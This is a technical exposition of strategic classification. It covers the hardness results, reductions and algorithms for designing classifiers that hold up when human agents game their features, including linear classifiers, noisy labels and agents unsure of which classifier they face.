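A classifier is truthful if no agent can gain by changing its features. When reach is transitive, the designer loses nothing by considering only truthful classifiers, because any closed set can be published unchanged. Economists call this the revelation principle. Zhang and Conitzer prove that it holds for every classifier if and only if reach is transitive.

Their example of how it fails has three points. Half the population starts at x1 and is unqualified, half starts at x2 and is qualified, and nobody starts at x3. Agents at x1 can move to x2 and agents at x2 can move to x3, but agents at x1 can't get to x3. A designer who accepts only x3 makes no errors, since the qualified agents move there and the unqualified ones can't reach it. A truthful classifier that accepts x2 must also accept x1, so every truthful classifier is wrong about half the population. A designer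 who ignores gaming and accepts x2 but not x1 is also wrong about half.

The designer can still run the minimum-cut algorithm on such a graph. It finds the best truthful classifier, which in this example is no better than a coin flip.

A problem can still be easy when reach is intransitive. Reach under a separable cost is usually intransitive. In the example of five agents with scores 1 to 5, the agent at 1 could reach 2 and the agent at 2 could reach 3, but the agent at 1 couldn't reach 3. The designer used this by setting the threshold at 4, so that the qualified agent at 3 had to move. That problem was easy because the agents' reaches were nested. Intransitivity means only that the designer may need to make agents move. Working out which agents to move, and where, can be easy or hard.

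### Partial verification

*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) extends the minimum cut to more than two outcomes. For example, a university might reject an applicant, put them on a wait list, accept them, or accept them with a scholarship. "Partial verification" means the designer can rule out some false claims but not others. For instance, people can pretend to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier.

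If all agents rank the outcomes in the same order, the network has a chain of nodes for each type of agent, with one node per outcome. Where the cut crosses a type's chain determines the outcome that type gets. Edges of infinite capacity between the chains ensure that an agent who can pass for another type gets an outcome at least as good as that type's. Computing a minimum cut finds the best deterministic truthful classifier in polynomial time. If the ability to pass for another type is transitive, no deterministic classifier does better, truthful or not.

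With three or more outcomes, the shared ranking is essential. Zhang and colleagues prove that if agents rank three outcomes differently, finding the best deterministic truthful classifier is NP-hard even when reach is transitive. Different preferences don't make the problem hard when there are only two outcomes, because an agent who wants to be rejected only reverses the direction of some pipes.

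The problem becomes easier if the designer may assign outcomes by lottery, because linear programming then finds the best truthful rule in polynomial time for any preferences. Lotteries can also achieve goals that no deterministic truthful rule can. Suppose two types of agent can pass for each other, and three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 to both. The designer wants to give the middle outcome to one type and either of the extremes to the other. A deterministic truthful rule can't do this because it has to give both types the same outcome. But a coin flip between the extremes is worth 2 on average, the same as the middle outcome, so neither type has a reason to imitate the other. When there are only two outcomes and everyone prefers the same one, lotteries don't improve on the best deterministic truthful classifier.

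Zhang and colleagues also consider designers whose costs depend on the whole set of accepted agents, such as a fixed overhead that applies once they accept anyone. Their algorithm requires the cost to be submodular, which means that the added cost of accepting an agent never rises as the set of accepted agents grows. They suggest applying it to limits on student numbers, but a limit has the opposite property, since an extra student adds no cost until the places run out.

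A limit on acceptances makes the problem NP-hard even when reach is transitive. Suppose each friendship in a social network is a qualified agent and each person is an unqualified one. Each person can pass for any friendship they belong to, so accepting a friendship also lets in both friends. Suppose also that friendships have much more weight than people, and that the limit leaves room for exactly k(k − 1)/2 friendships and k people. The designer can accept k(k − 1)/2 friendships only if k of the people are all friends with one another, and finding such a group is NP-hard.

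Zhang and colleagues prove, by a reduction from MinSAT, that without transitivity the problem is NP-hard even with two outcomes, identical preferences and no limit on numbers. A MinSAT instance is a list of clauses, each made of literals (variables or their negations) joined by "or". The task is to set the variables to true or false so that as few clauses as possible are true.

In the reduction, each variable becomes an agent whom the designer must accept and who can pass for either of its two literals. Each clause becomes an agent whom the designer would rather reject and who can pass for any of its literals. Clauses can also pass for any variable, so accepting a variable's own point would mean accepting every clause. For each variable, the designer has to accept one of the two literals, and with it every clause that contains that literal. The number of errors is the number of clauses that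 the corresponding assignment makes true.

The problem is hard because a variable's agent can be accepted at either of two points, and each point admits different clause agents. Transitive reach rules this out, because anyone who can reach a qualified agent's own point can also reach every other point open to that agent. Accepting the agent at its own point therefore admits the fewest others.

### The reduction from 3SAT

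The costs in the MinSAT reduction are asymmetric, since clauses can pass for variables but not the reverse. Hardt and colleagues prove that the learning problem is still hard when costs behave like distances, which are the same in both directions. They use a reduction from 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment makes every clause true in a formula whose clauses each have three literals. Equivalently, it asks whether one can pick a literal from each of the m clauses without any two picks contradicting each other, as "x" and "not x" do.

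In the reduction, any two distinct points are either 1.5 or 2.5 apart. These distances obey the triangle inequality because a detour through a third point has length at least 3. An agent with a budget of 2 can move a distance of 1.5 but not 2.5, so Hardt and colleagues can construct any reach graph in which every arrow runs both ways. They use four kinds of points, where K is a large number.

| Point | Represents | Label | Weight | Weight if m = 3 | Within reach |
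|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A pair of clauses | + | 2K | 2K | R, and the Q points for those clauses |
| Q | Two literals from different clauses that don't contradict each other | − | 1 | 1 | The P point for those clauses and the L points for those literals |
| L | One literal in one clause | − | K(m − 1 − 1/m) | 5K/3 | The Q points that use the literal |
| R | Nothing in the formula | − | Km(m − 1) | 6K | Every P point |

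Reach is not transitive. An agent at an L point can reach a Q point, and an agent at that Q point can reach a P point, but the agent at the L point can't reach the P point.

A designer who rejects everyone is wrong only about the P points, and so must let some of them in to do better. Accepting a P point or R also lets in the agents at R, who weigh as much as all the P points together, so this can't improve on rejecting everyone. Accepting an L point lets in only unqualified agents. The designer can therefore do better only by accepting Q points. Each one lets in its P point, for a gain of 2K, but also its two L points and the Q point itself.

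In the formula with the three clauses (x or y or z), (not x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z), picking x from the first clause, y from the second and z from the third is consistent. If the designer accepts only the Q point for the pair x and y, one P point gets in, for a gain of 2K, but two L points also get in, for a loss of 10K/3, so the designer is worse off. An L point counts only once, no matter how many accepted Q points it can reach. If the designer accepts the Q points for all three pairs of picks, three P points get in, for a gain of 6K, and only three L points get in, for a loss of 5K. The net gain is K - 3, after subtracting 3 for the Q points.

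Every other choice loses. The table leaves out the small weight of the Q points.

| Pairs of clauses let in | Literals used | Net gain in units of K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 − 10/3 = −4/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 − 20/3 = −8/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 − 20/3 = −2/3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 − 25/3 = −7/3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 − 10 = −4 |

If the designer lets in all three pairs but uses different literals of the same clause for different pairs, that requires at least four L points, which is too many. If the formula can't be satisfied, no set of three picks has all three Q points, because a contradictory pair has no Q point.

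The same weights work for any larger number of clauses. If the accepted Q points involve literals from q clauses, the designer gains at most q(q − 1) units of K and loses at least q(m − 1 − 1/m). The difference is q(q − m + 1/m), which is negative unless q = m, when it equals 1. Even one unnecessary literal increases the loss by m − 1 − 1/m, which is more than 1 when m is at least 3. So the designer can do better than rejecting everyone if and only if the formula can be satisfied.

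(The printed proof contains two slips that don't affect the result. With A for the set of accepted Q points and B for the L points they let in, the gain is K(2|A| − |B|(m − 1 − 1/m)) − |A|. The paper's displayed formula adds the term with |B| instead of subtracting it, which would make every choice profitable. The paper also says that R outweighs the rest of the population. It doesn't with the weight chosen, but it only has to match the P points.)

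### How close to the optimum

The theorem is about populations in which everyone has equal weight, so Hardt and colleagues replace each weighted point with as many copies as its weight, at a distance of 1.5 from one another. Accepting one copy lets in all of them. The population then has about 5Km² members, and satisfying the formula adds about K correct decisions, so the designer has to detect a difference in accuracy of about 1/(5m²). This is nearly 4 percentage points with three clauses and about 0.002 with 100.

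Hardt and colleagues choose K to express the difference in accuracy as a power of the population size, since a larger K adds copies without changing that difference. If K = m^(2/η), |X|^(−η) falls below 1/(5m²) once m is large enough. For η = 0.1, K is m²⁰, and m must reach about 1,400 clauses, which gives a population of about 10⁷⁰ members. The population size, about 5m²², is still polynomial in m, as the reduction requires. The number of distinct points, N, is only about 5m², so the difference in accuracy is about 1/N.

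The theorem therefore implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm gets within |X|^(−η) of the strategic optimum on every finite population with a metric cost. This holds for any constant η > 0, even when the designer knows every label.

The theorem doesn't address a designer who would accept a fixed error, such as 1%. A designer who chooses the better of accepting everyone and rejecting everyone always gets at least half the population right, which is within 50 percentage points of the optimum. But a simpler reduction shows that guaranteeing some smaller gaps is infeasible. It starts from a network in which everyone has exactly three friends. As in the example of limited places, each friendship is a qualified agent and each person an unqualified one, but here all agents have equal weight. The distance between a person and a friendship is 1.5 if the person belongs to it, and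 all other distances are 2.5.

A friendship can now get in through either of its two members. Accepting a person's point lets in that person and all three of their friendships. Accepting a friendship's point lets in both friends and no other friendship, so it is never the better choice. The minimum number of errors is therefore the size of the smallest group that includes at least one member of every friendship, called a minimum vertex cover. Since each person belongs to only three friendships, this group makes up at least a fifth of the population, which includes both people and friendships.

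Complexity theorists have known since the 1990s that, for networks of this kind, even coming within some constant factor of the minimum is NP-hard. Getting within ε of the strategic optimum is therefore NP-hard for some constant ε > 0. This implies the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, because |X|^(−η) falls below any constant once the population is large enough. But the constant is small, and the argument doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that always gets within 5 percentage points of the optimum.

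The task may be easier if the designer must not accept a single unqualified agent. For any reach graph, the best classifier then accepts exactly the points that no unqualified agent can reach. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) shows that an efficient algorithm also exists when some agents can become qualified instead of only appearing so. It also proves that the problem becomes hard once the designer tolerates a limited number of unqualified agents. However, the strict rule can force the designer to reject everyone, as in the networks of friends and the 3SAT reduction, where unqualified agents can reach every point.

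The designer can also find the exact optimum, in about |X|² steps, when agents differ only in a single score and the cost of a move is the distance between the scores, even though reach is then neither transitive nor nested. The designer goes through the scores from lowest to highest and records, for each score y, the best surplus possible if y is the highest accepted score. To compute it, the designer tries each lower score z as the next accepted one below y. Accepting y then adds only the agents who are within 2 of y and at least 2 above z, regardless of which scores below z are accepted. The 3SAT reduction doesn't work on a line because it needs R to be within reach of many P points that are out of reach of one another, and on a line there can be at most two such points.

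## Linear classifiers and the preferences that make them hard to fit

When agents have many numerical features, a designer usually publishes a weighted total with a cutoff. Such a linear classifier accepts features x when w·x + b ≥ 0, where w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the weighted total and −b is the cutoff. Gaming makes a linear classifier no harder to fit if all agents want acceptance equally and face the same distance-like cost for changing their features, but if some qualified agents want acceptance more than some unqualified ones, fitting can become NP-hard.

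### How far gaming shifts the boundary

Suppose the cost of a move is a norm l of the displacement, such as its straight-line length. The dual norm of w, written l*(w), is the largest increase in the weighted total that an agent can buy for a cost of 1. An agent whose total falls short of the cutoff by s must therefore pay s/l*(w) to reach it. An agent with preference value r > 0 will pay up to r, so after gaming the classifier accepts the agent exactly when

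w·x + b ≥ −r·l*(w).

The formula assumes that an agent moves when the cost is exactly r. Sundaram and colleagues show that the same formula holds when r is negative. An agent with negative r wants to be rejected and will move below the cutoff if the cost is at most |r|, so the classifier accepts it only if its total is at least |r|·l*(w) above the cutoff. In effect, gaming lowers each agent's cutoff by r·l*(w).

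Suppose 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ ≥ 5 separates qualified from unqualified agents on their true features, and each agent can move a straight-line distance of up to 1. The dual norm of straight-line distance is the ordinary length of the weight vector w, which is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the designer should publish a cutoff of 5 + 1 = 6. A qualified agent at (5, 2.5) has a total of exactly 5 and can reach 6 by moving to (5.6, 3.3). An unqualified agent with a total of 4.9 can reach at most 5.9.

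The right cutoff depends on the norm used to measure cost. If the cost is the sum of the changes in the two features, agents change only the feature with the larger weight, which raises their score by 0.8, so the cutoff should be 5.8. If agents can change both features by 1 at once, their score rises by 1.4, and the cutoff should be 6.4.

When all agents share one value r, the designer can therefore fit an ordinary linear classifier to the unaltered training data and raise its cutoff by r·l*(w). The best linear classifier then performs as well with gaming as without it, whereas under separable costs gaming can lower the best achievable performance. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) notes that the set of rules linear classifiers produce after gaming is still the set of linear classifiers, while most other families change. The method requires features with no upper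 limit, because otherwise agents may be unable to reach the raised cutoff. It also requires unaltered data, and a designer who sees only altered features needs something like the strategic perceptron, an online method.

### Gaps and overlaps

Now suppose all qualified agents have one value, R, and all unqualified agents have another, ρ. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change the classifier, so the designer can scale them to make l*(w) = 1. To classify everyone correctly with a cutoff of t, the designer then needs every qualified agent's total to be at least t − R and every unqualified agent's total to be below t − ρ.

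If ρ is larger than R, the totals of the two groups must be more than ρ − R apart. For example, spammers want a filter to pass their messages, and an attacker might also want it to block legitimate ones. With ρ = 1 and R = −1, a cutoff of 5 works if legitimate messages have totals of 6 or more and spam has totals below 4.

If R is larger than ρ, the totals may overlap by almost R − ρ. In an extreme case, all agents have identical features, but qualified agents have r = 3 and unqualified agents have r = 1. No classifier could tell them apart without gaming, but if the designer publishes a cutoff 2 above everyone's current total, only the qualified agents will find it worth reaching. Gaming helps the designer here because the effort agents are willing to make reveals who is qualified.

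Sundaram and colleagues call preferences adversarial if every unqualified agent has r ≥ 0 and every qualified agent has r ≤ 0, and essentially adversarial if every unqualified agent's r is at least as high as every qualified agent's. The second definition also covers populations without gaming, where every r is 0, and populations in which everyone wants acceptance equally. Under essentially adversarial preferences, if a linear classifier labels everyone correctly after gaming, some linear classifier also labels everyone correctly from their true features.

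The table gives the results for d features in the realizable case. A seminorm is like a norm but can assign zero cost to some moves.

| Preferences | Same seminorm for everyone | A different seminorm for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Strategic VC dimension d + 1 − dim(V); strategic ERM polynomial | Strategic VC dimension can be infinite; strategic ERM polynomial |
| Essentially adversarial | Strategic VC dimension d + 1 − dim(V); strategic ERM polynomial | Strategic VC dimension can be infinite; strategic ERM NP-hard |
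| Arbitrary | Strategic VC dimension d + 1 − dim(V); strategic ERM NP-hard | Strategic VC dimension can be infinite; strategic ERM NP-hard |

### How many examples

V is the space of directions in which agents can move any distance for free. If agents can change one of ten features for free, the strategic VC dimension is 10 + 1 − dim(V) = 10 + 1 − 1 = 10. A classifier that gives weight to a free direction gives every agent its preferred label, since every agent can move along that direction to cross the boundary. Such a classifier adds no new pattern of labels, so only the other directions count toward the strategic VC dimension.

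Differences in r don't raise the dimension, because they only add a constant to each agent's total. Suppose no moves are free, there are more than d + 1 agents, and every classifier is scaled so that l*(w) = 1. Each classifier gives each agent a number, w·x + b. The lists of these numbers, one list per classifier, lie in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions, so some fixed coefficients, not all zero, make the weighted sum of the numbers zero for every classifier. After each agent's r is added to its number, the weighted sum may no longer be zero, but it is still the same for every classifier. If it is negative, no classifier can reject exactly the agents with negative coefficients, because every term of the sum would then be zero or positive. If it is positive, the same argument works with the signs of the coefficients reversed. A sum of zero needs a short extra argument.

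If agents have different costs, the dimension can be infinite with only two features, even when everyone has r = 1. In the construction of Sundaram and colleagues, n agents all start at the center of a circle. The circle has 2ⁿ marked points, one for each possible group of agents. Each agent can reach a polygon whose corners are the marked points for the groups it belongs to and the mirror images of those points through the center. The mirror images make the cost a norm. To accept only agents 1 and 3, the designer publishes a line that cuts off a sliver of the circle containing only the marked point for that group. Agents 1 and 3 can both reach that point, and no other agent can reach any part of the sliver. The designer can produce all 2ⁿ patterns this way, for any n.

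The construction works only if agents' reaches have different shapes. If agents' costs are the same norm multiplied by different factors, dividing each agent's value by its factor gives an equivalent problem with a single cost function, and the dimension is at most d + 1. The definition of separable costs also lets them differ between agents, but the dimension is at most 2 because the reaches are nested.

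### Why a gap is easier to find than an overlap

Strategic ERM in the realizable case means finding w and b that satisfy three conditions:

- w·x + b ≥ −r for every qualified agent in the sample
- w·x + b < −r for every unqualified agent in the sample
- l*(w) = 1

Fast general methods exist when the set of solutions is convex, meaning that a blend of any two solutions is also a solution. The first two conditions are linear and so cause no trouble. The third isn't convex. For straight-line distance, it confines w to the surface of a sphere, and the midpoint between two points on the surface lies inside. Sundaram and colleagues replace it with l*(w) ≤ 1, which allows the whole ball, and solve the resulting convex problem. (They also maximize a small slack ε in the second condition, to deal with the strict inequality.)

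The solution may have l*(w) = α < 1, in which case it isn't yet a solution to the original problem. When preferences are essentially adversarial, the designer can repair it. Let s be a number between the highest r among qualified agents and the lowest r among unqualified ones, and let u = w·x + b be an agent's number under the relaxed solution. The repaired classifier gives the agent

−s + (u + s)/α.

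This stretches all the numbers away from −s and raises l*(w) to 1. A qualified agent has u ≥ −r ≥ −s, so stretching moves u up. An unqualified agent has u < −r ≤ −s, so stretching moves u down. Each agent therefore stays on the correct side of its own cutoff, −r.

The repair fails if the designer is relying on an overlap, because shrinking w brings all the totals closer together and makes any overlap look smaller. Suppose the only feature is a test score. Qualified agents at scores 0 and 8 have r = 3, and an unqualified agent at 4 has r = 1. The relaxed problem has the solution w = 0 and b = −2, which accepts everyone with r of at least 2. But no published cutoff accepts both qualified agents and rejects the unqualified one. A cutoff that accepts high scores must be 3 or lower to let in the agent at 0, but then the agent at 4 passes too. A cutoff that accepts low scores must be 5 or higher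 to let in the agent at 8, which also lets in the agent at 4.

When each agent has its own seminorm, the designer can't scale w to make every agent's dual norm equal to 1, so the stretching argument no longer applies. The problem is still convex if preferences are adversarial. A qualified agent who wants to be rejected gets the right label only if the classifier accepts *every* point within its reach. Each of those points puts a linear condition on w and b, and the pairs (w, b) that satisfy all the conditions form a convex set. A qualified agent who wants to be accepted needs only *one* accepted point within reach, and the pairs that satisfy at least one of the conditions generally don't form a convex set.

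*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) extends the adversarial case to reaches of almost any shape. ("Halfspace" is another name for a linear classifier.) The method requires a separation oracle, a subroutine that takes an agent and a point and either confirms that the point is within reach or returns a plane with the point on one side and the reach on the other. The designer uses the ellipsoid method, which starts with a region that contains all the solutions and tests the classifier at its center. If some agent can reach a point that the classifier gets wrong, that point rules out about half of the region, and the designer repeats the test on a smaller region. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of features and the number of digits in the data. The reach doesn't have to be convex, because a linear classifier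 that is right about every point in a set is also right about every blend of those points. Montasser and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that any fast method for checking whether an agent can defeat a linear classifier gives a fast, approximate separation oracle.

### The hardness proofs

For arbitrary preferences, Sundaram and colleagues use a reduction from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of d positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For the list 3, 1, 2, 2, the reduction builds a population of 11 agents with four features and straight-line costs.

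| True features | Agents | Qualified | Value r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in one feature, 0 in the others | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| 2 in one feature, 0 in the others | 4 | No | Just under 1 |
| (3, 1, 2, 2) | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| (6, 2, 4, 4) | 1 | No | Just under 2 |
| (9, 3, 6, 6) | 1 | Yes | 2 |

The last three agents lie on a line through the origin, with features in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. The unqualified agent is in the middle, so its total is the average of the other two. The qualified agents' totals must be at most 2 below the cutoff, and the unqualified agent's must be at least about 2 below it, so all three totals must be essentially equal. Since the totals are also in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, they must be 0, and the cutoff must be 2.

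The other eight agents keep each weight between −½ and ½. With a cutoff of 2, a qualified agent with a 4 in some feature can get in only if the weight on that feature is at least −½, and an unqualified agent with a 2 stays out only if the weight is at most ½. Since the squares of the four weights must add up to 1, every weight must be ½ or −½. The total for (3, 1, 2, 2) is then zero only if the numbers with positive weights have the same sum as those with negative weights. Here the weights (½, ½, −½, −½) work because 3 + 1 = 2 + 2. If the list had no equal split, no linear classifier would classify all 11 agents correctly.

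For a list of d integers, the reduction uses 2d + 3 agents and replaces the 4 and 2 in the first two rows with 2√d and √d. All the values are positive, so the hardness doesn't depend on any agent wanting to be rejected.

(The original theorem gives the cost as the *square* of the straight-line distance, but the proof treats it as the distance itself. In the journal version, Sundaram and colleagues correct the theorem but leave the square in the proof. The result holds for both costs, since under a squared cost an agent with value r² can move exactly as far as an agent with value r can under the plain one.)

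The partition problem is hard only when the integers have many digits, but fitting can be hard even without such precise data. A variant of the reduction avoids large numbers and uses only two values, R for qualified agents and R − 2 for unqualified ones. The totals of the two groups may then overlap by just under 2. The reduction places a qualified agent at a distance of √d from the origin in each direction along every feature, and an unqualified agent very slightly closer. The limit on the overlap keeps every weight from being noticeably larger than 1/√d in size, so each weight must be almost exactly 1/√d or −1/√d, which stand for "true" and "false". Further qualified agents, with entries of √d or −√d in three features, encode clauses that must contain both a true and a false literal. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies all such clauses is NP-hard. With two values, fitting is easy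 if the unqualified agents' value is at least as high as the qualified agents', and NP-hard in general if it is lower.

Sundaram and colleagues' other hardness result covers essentially adversarial preferences with a different cost for each agent. To get such preferences, they take the first hard population and reduce every qualified agent's value to 0.5. They also reduce those agents' costs in proportion, to an eighth or a quarter of the distance, so every agent can still move exactly as far as before and the problem is unchanged.

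So a designer should compare how far agents can move, not how much they want to be accepted. Suppose everyone gains equally from acceptance, but moving the same distance costs one group twice as much as the other. Qualified members of the lower-cost group may then be able to move further than unqualified members of the other group, which makes fitting a single linear classifier to both groups NP-hard by the two-value argument. The problem is easy again if the designer can verify each agent's group and is allowed to use a separate cutoff for each group. The designer then fits one set of weights to the true features and raises each group's cutoff by the amount its members can raise their scores by moving.

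### What the hardness rules out

The hardness results are about strategic ERM, but a standard argument extends them to proper learners, which always output a classifier from the family they are compared against, here the linear classifiers. Suppose a fast proper learner existed. Given random draws from the 2d + 3 agents in the reduction and a target error below 1/(2d + 3), it would have to output a linear classifier that is correct on every agent, which would solve the partition problem. So no fast proper learner exists unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

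However, the argument works only if the permitted error shrinks as the number of features grows. In the example above, the weights (½, ½, ½, ½) with a cutoff of 2 classify every agent correctly except the unqualified one at (6, 2, 4, 4). Equal weights also misclassify only one agent in the general construction, which is one in 203 when there are 100 features. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast proper learner that is allowed a fixed error of 1%.

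An improper learner may output something outside the family. In ordinary learning, this can make a hard problem easy, because any accurate predictor is acceptable. Here, the learner could treat r as an extra feature and fit a rule w·x + βr + b ≥ 0 with any weight β on r. This takes polynomial time in the realizable case, even with arbitrary preferences. But a published linear classifier produces only rules with β = l*(w). In the example with scores 0, 4 and 8, the rule "accept if r is at least 2" predicts every true label, but no published cutoff produces those labels.

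The designer also can't apply such a rule directly. The journal version assumes that the designer knows r for the training data, perhaps as an estimate of how much a loan or a university place is worth to someone, but not for the agents classified later. The designer doesn't see those agents' true features either. If the designer asked agents for their r and accepted those who reported at least 2, everyone would report at least 2. The designer needs a rule that works on the features agents choose to present once they know the rule, so an accurate model of who should be accepted isn't enough.

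A designer can still publish a non-linear classifier of the presented features. In the same example, accepting only the scores 1 and 7 classifies all three agents correctly, because the qualified agents each move by 1 and the unqualified agent would have to move by 3. But the designer has to work out how agents respond to the more complicated classifier, and the sample bound for linear classifiers no longer applies.

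Improper learning is more promising when preferences are adversarial. A classifier that gives the right label at every point within an agent's reach is safe to publish, whatever its form, because the agent can't change the outcome. Montasser and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that every family with a finite VC dimension is learnable in this sense, though the learner may have to be improper and the number of examples may be exponential in the dimension. The theorem allows each feature vector to have its own reach. So when features determine costs, an infinite strategic VC dimension leaves strategic ERM without a guarantee but doesn't make learning impossible in the adversarial case.

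### Noisy labels

All the polynomial-time results so far assume that some linear classifier makes no errors. Without that assumption, in the agnostic case, fitting a linear classifier is NP-hard even without gaming, which corresponds to r = 0 for everyone. Montasser and colleagues also cite results showing that even doing slightly better than chance is intractable. A shared positive r doesn't help, because the strategic problem is then the ordinary one with a shifted cutoff. Under separable costs, gaming removed this difficulty by lowering the best achievable accuracy, but a shared r leaves that accuracy unchanged.

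Learning is feasible under milder noise, where some linear classifier would classify everyone correctly but each recorded label is wrong with probability η < ½, independently of the others. If all agents want acceptance equally, the designer can use any noise-tolerant method for ordinary linear classifiers and shift the cutoff. Montasser and colleagues solve the harder, adversarial version, in which each agent wants the opposite of its recorded label and can move up to a distance γ.

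They start from the fact that a linear classifier withstands all moves of up to γ exactly when every agent is on the correct side by more than γ, with w scaled as before. They then minimize a convex penalty on each agent's distance from the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side. The penalty falls steeply up to a distance of γ and more gently beyond it. The noise rate sets the ratio of the two slopes, about 9 to 1 for η = 0.1. The running time is polynomial in the number of features, 1/ε, 1/γ and 1/(1 − 2η), and the error on the noisy labels is at most η + ε.

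The data must be separable with the full γ, but the guarantee holds only against agents who can move slightly less far, such as 0.9γ. The designer should therefore assume that agents can move somewhat farther than they really can.

If the errors follow no pattern, even adversarial preferences lead to a hard problem. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) proves that no fast proper learner can guarantee an error within any constant factor of the best possible, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm. The proof starts with a noisy problem that is hard without gaming and adds a feature equal to the true label. Without gaming, this feature would make classification trivial, but agents can change every feature by up to 0.5. Many copies of one extra agent prevent the classifier from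 putting more than half of its total weight on the new feature. Gaming then cancels at least as much as the new feature contributes, so the designer still has to solve the original hard problem.

Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain an algorithm by relaxing the goal in two ways. The classifier only has to withstand moves of up to (1 − ν)γ, and its error may be up to 1 + δ times the lowest error possible against moves of up to γ, plus ε. The algorithm builds on an online learner, which updates its classifier after each mistake and makes at most M mistakes on noise-free data.

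1. Run the online learner on the examples collected so far, starting with none.
2. If the resulting classifier is wrong about no one in the sample, stop and return it. Otherwise, stop and return it with probability ½.
3. If not stopping, pick a random agent that the classifier gets wrong, add it to the examples, and go back to step 1.

An added agent can mislead the online learner if the best classifier also gets that agent wrong. But as long as the current classifier makes too many errors, a random agent it misclassifies is one the best classifier gets right with probability at least δ/2. A run succeeds if this happens about M times in a row, so the designer repeats the procedure roughly (1/δ)^M times, up to a constant in the exponent, and keeps the best classifier found across the runs.

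For straight-line distance, M is of order 1/(ν²γ²), where γ is measured as a fraction of the radius of the region containing the data. The running time is polynomial in the number of features if ν, γ and δ are fixed, but it can still be very large. For example, 1/(ν²γ²) is 400 when γ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1. The bound improves when agents can move farther, because the benchmark classifier must also withstand these longer moves.

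If agents can change every feature by up to γ at once, M also grows with the logarithm of the number of features, d, and the running time becomes d raised to a power of order 1/γ² for fixed ν and δ. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that proper learners can't run much faster, assuming the gap exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger form of the exponential-time hypothesis. The matching lower bound for straight-line distance in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) relies on the same assumption, but the algorithms and the NP-hardness result don't. Both papers left open whether improper learners could be much faster.

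## Agents unsure of the classifier, and how many oracle calls they need

The results so far assume that agents know exactly which classifier they face. In practice, credit bureaus keep their scoring formulas secret, and a job applicant may know only what similar firms tend to ask. Cohen and colleagues give such agents a prior, which is a list of n classifiers with a probability for each. The designer uses one fixed classifier from the list. Acceptance is worth 1, so an agent with true features x presents the features z that maximize

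P(z passes) − c(x, z).

Suppose an applicant considers three tests equally likely. Preparing for the easiest one costs 0.2, preparing for the easiest two costs 0.5, and preparing for all three costs 0.9. The payoffs are 0.13, 0.17 and 0.10, so the applicant should prepare for two tests and accept a one-in-three risk of failing.

The agent therefore has to choose which of 2ⁿ sets of classifiers to pass. For any set, the projection oracle returns the lowest-cost features that pass all the classifiers in it.

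More cautious agents do not face this choice. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study agents who move only if the move guarantees acceptance. Such an agent needs only one projection, onto the set of points that every listed classifier accepts. For linear classifiers and convex costs, this is a routine convex program. It remains manageable even when the designer announces only a range for each weight, which makes the list infinite. For each point, the harshest classifier puts the lowest weight on each positive feature and the highest on each negative one. The algorithm finds this classifier for the current point, adds it to a short list, recomputes the projection and repeats. In experiments, it needed at most about as many rounds as there were features. Its worst case is exponential, but the ellipsoid method, though slower in practice, guarantees polynomial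 time.

### A hidden set of classifiers

For agents who maximize their expected payoff, Cohen and colleagues prove the lower bound of order 2ⁿ/√n calls by hiding one good move among many bad ones. The agent starts at the origin of a plane, the cost of a move is its distance, and each of the n classifiers has probability 1/n. The proof assumes that n is even and ε is smaller than 1/n.

| Points | Accepted by | Distance | Payoff |
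|---|---|---|---|
| One for each set of n/2 − 1 classifiers | Exactly that set | ½ − ε | ε − 1/n (negative) |
| One for each set of n/2 classifiers | Exactly that set | ½ + ε | −ε |
| One extra point for a hidden set of n/2 classifiers | Exactly the hidden set | ½ − ε | ε |
| The origin | No classifier | 0 | 0 |

All other points fail every classifier. The extra point is therefore the best response, and the agent has to find it.

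A call that requires a point to pass more than n/2 classifiers finds no point. A call that requires fewer than n/2 passes gives no information about the hidden set, because a point from the first row is as close as the extra point and the oracle can return it instead. Requiring the point to fail certain classifiers doesn't help, since some point from the first row meets the conditions whenever the extra point does. A call can find the extra point only if the classifiers it requires the point to pass are exactly the n/2 in the hidden set.

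Each call therefore tests at most one candidate. With 20 classifiers, an agent who wants to succeed with probability 2/3 must test about two thirds of the 184,756 candidates, or about 123,000. If the hidden set is random, no order of testing improves on this. With n classifiers, there are about 0.8 · 2ⁿ/√n candidates, which gives the bound.

### Counting regions

If the classifiers are linear and there are few features, the agent can manage with far fewer oracle calls. The boundaries of n linear classifiers divide the space into regions. All points in a region pass the same classifiers, so the agent only needs to consider the one that is easiest to reach. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm lists the regions by adding the boundaries one at a time, calls the oracle once for each region, and picks the point with the highest payoff.

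In the plane, the n-th line crosses the n − 1 earlier lines in at most n − 1 points, which divide it into at most n pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the new line adds at most n regions. The plane starts as one region, so 20 lines produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions.

With d features, a new boundary is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the number of regions it splits is the number of regions that the other boundaries cut out on it. If R(n, d) is the maximum number of regions, then

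R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

The solution is the number of ways to choose at most d of the n classifiers, which is of order nᵈ for fixed d. With 20 classifiers, the maximum rises from 211 regions for two features to 21,700 for five and 616,666 for ten. With 20 features it reaches 2²⁰, so the algorithm is no better than trying every set.

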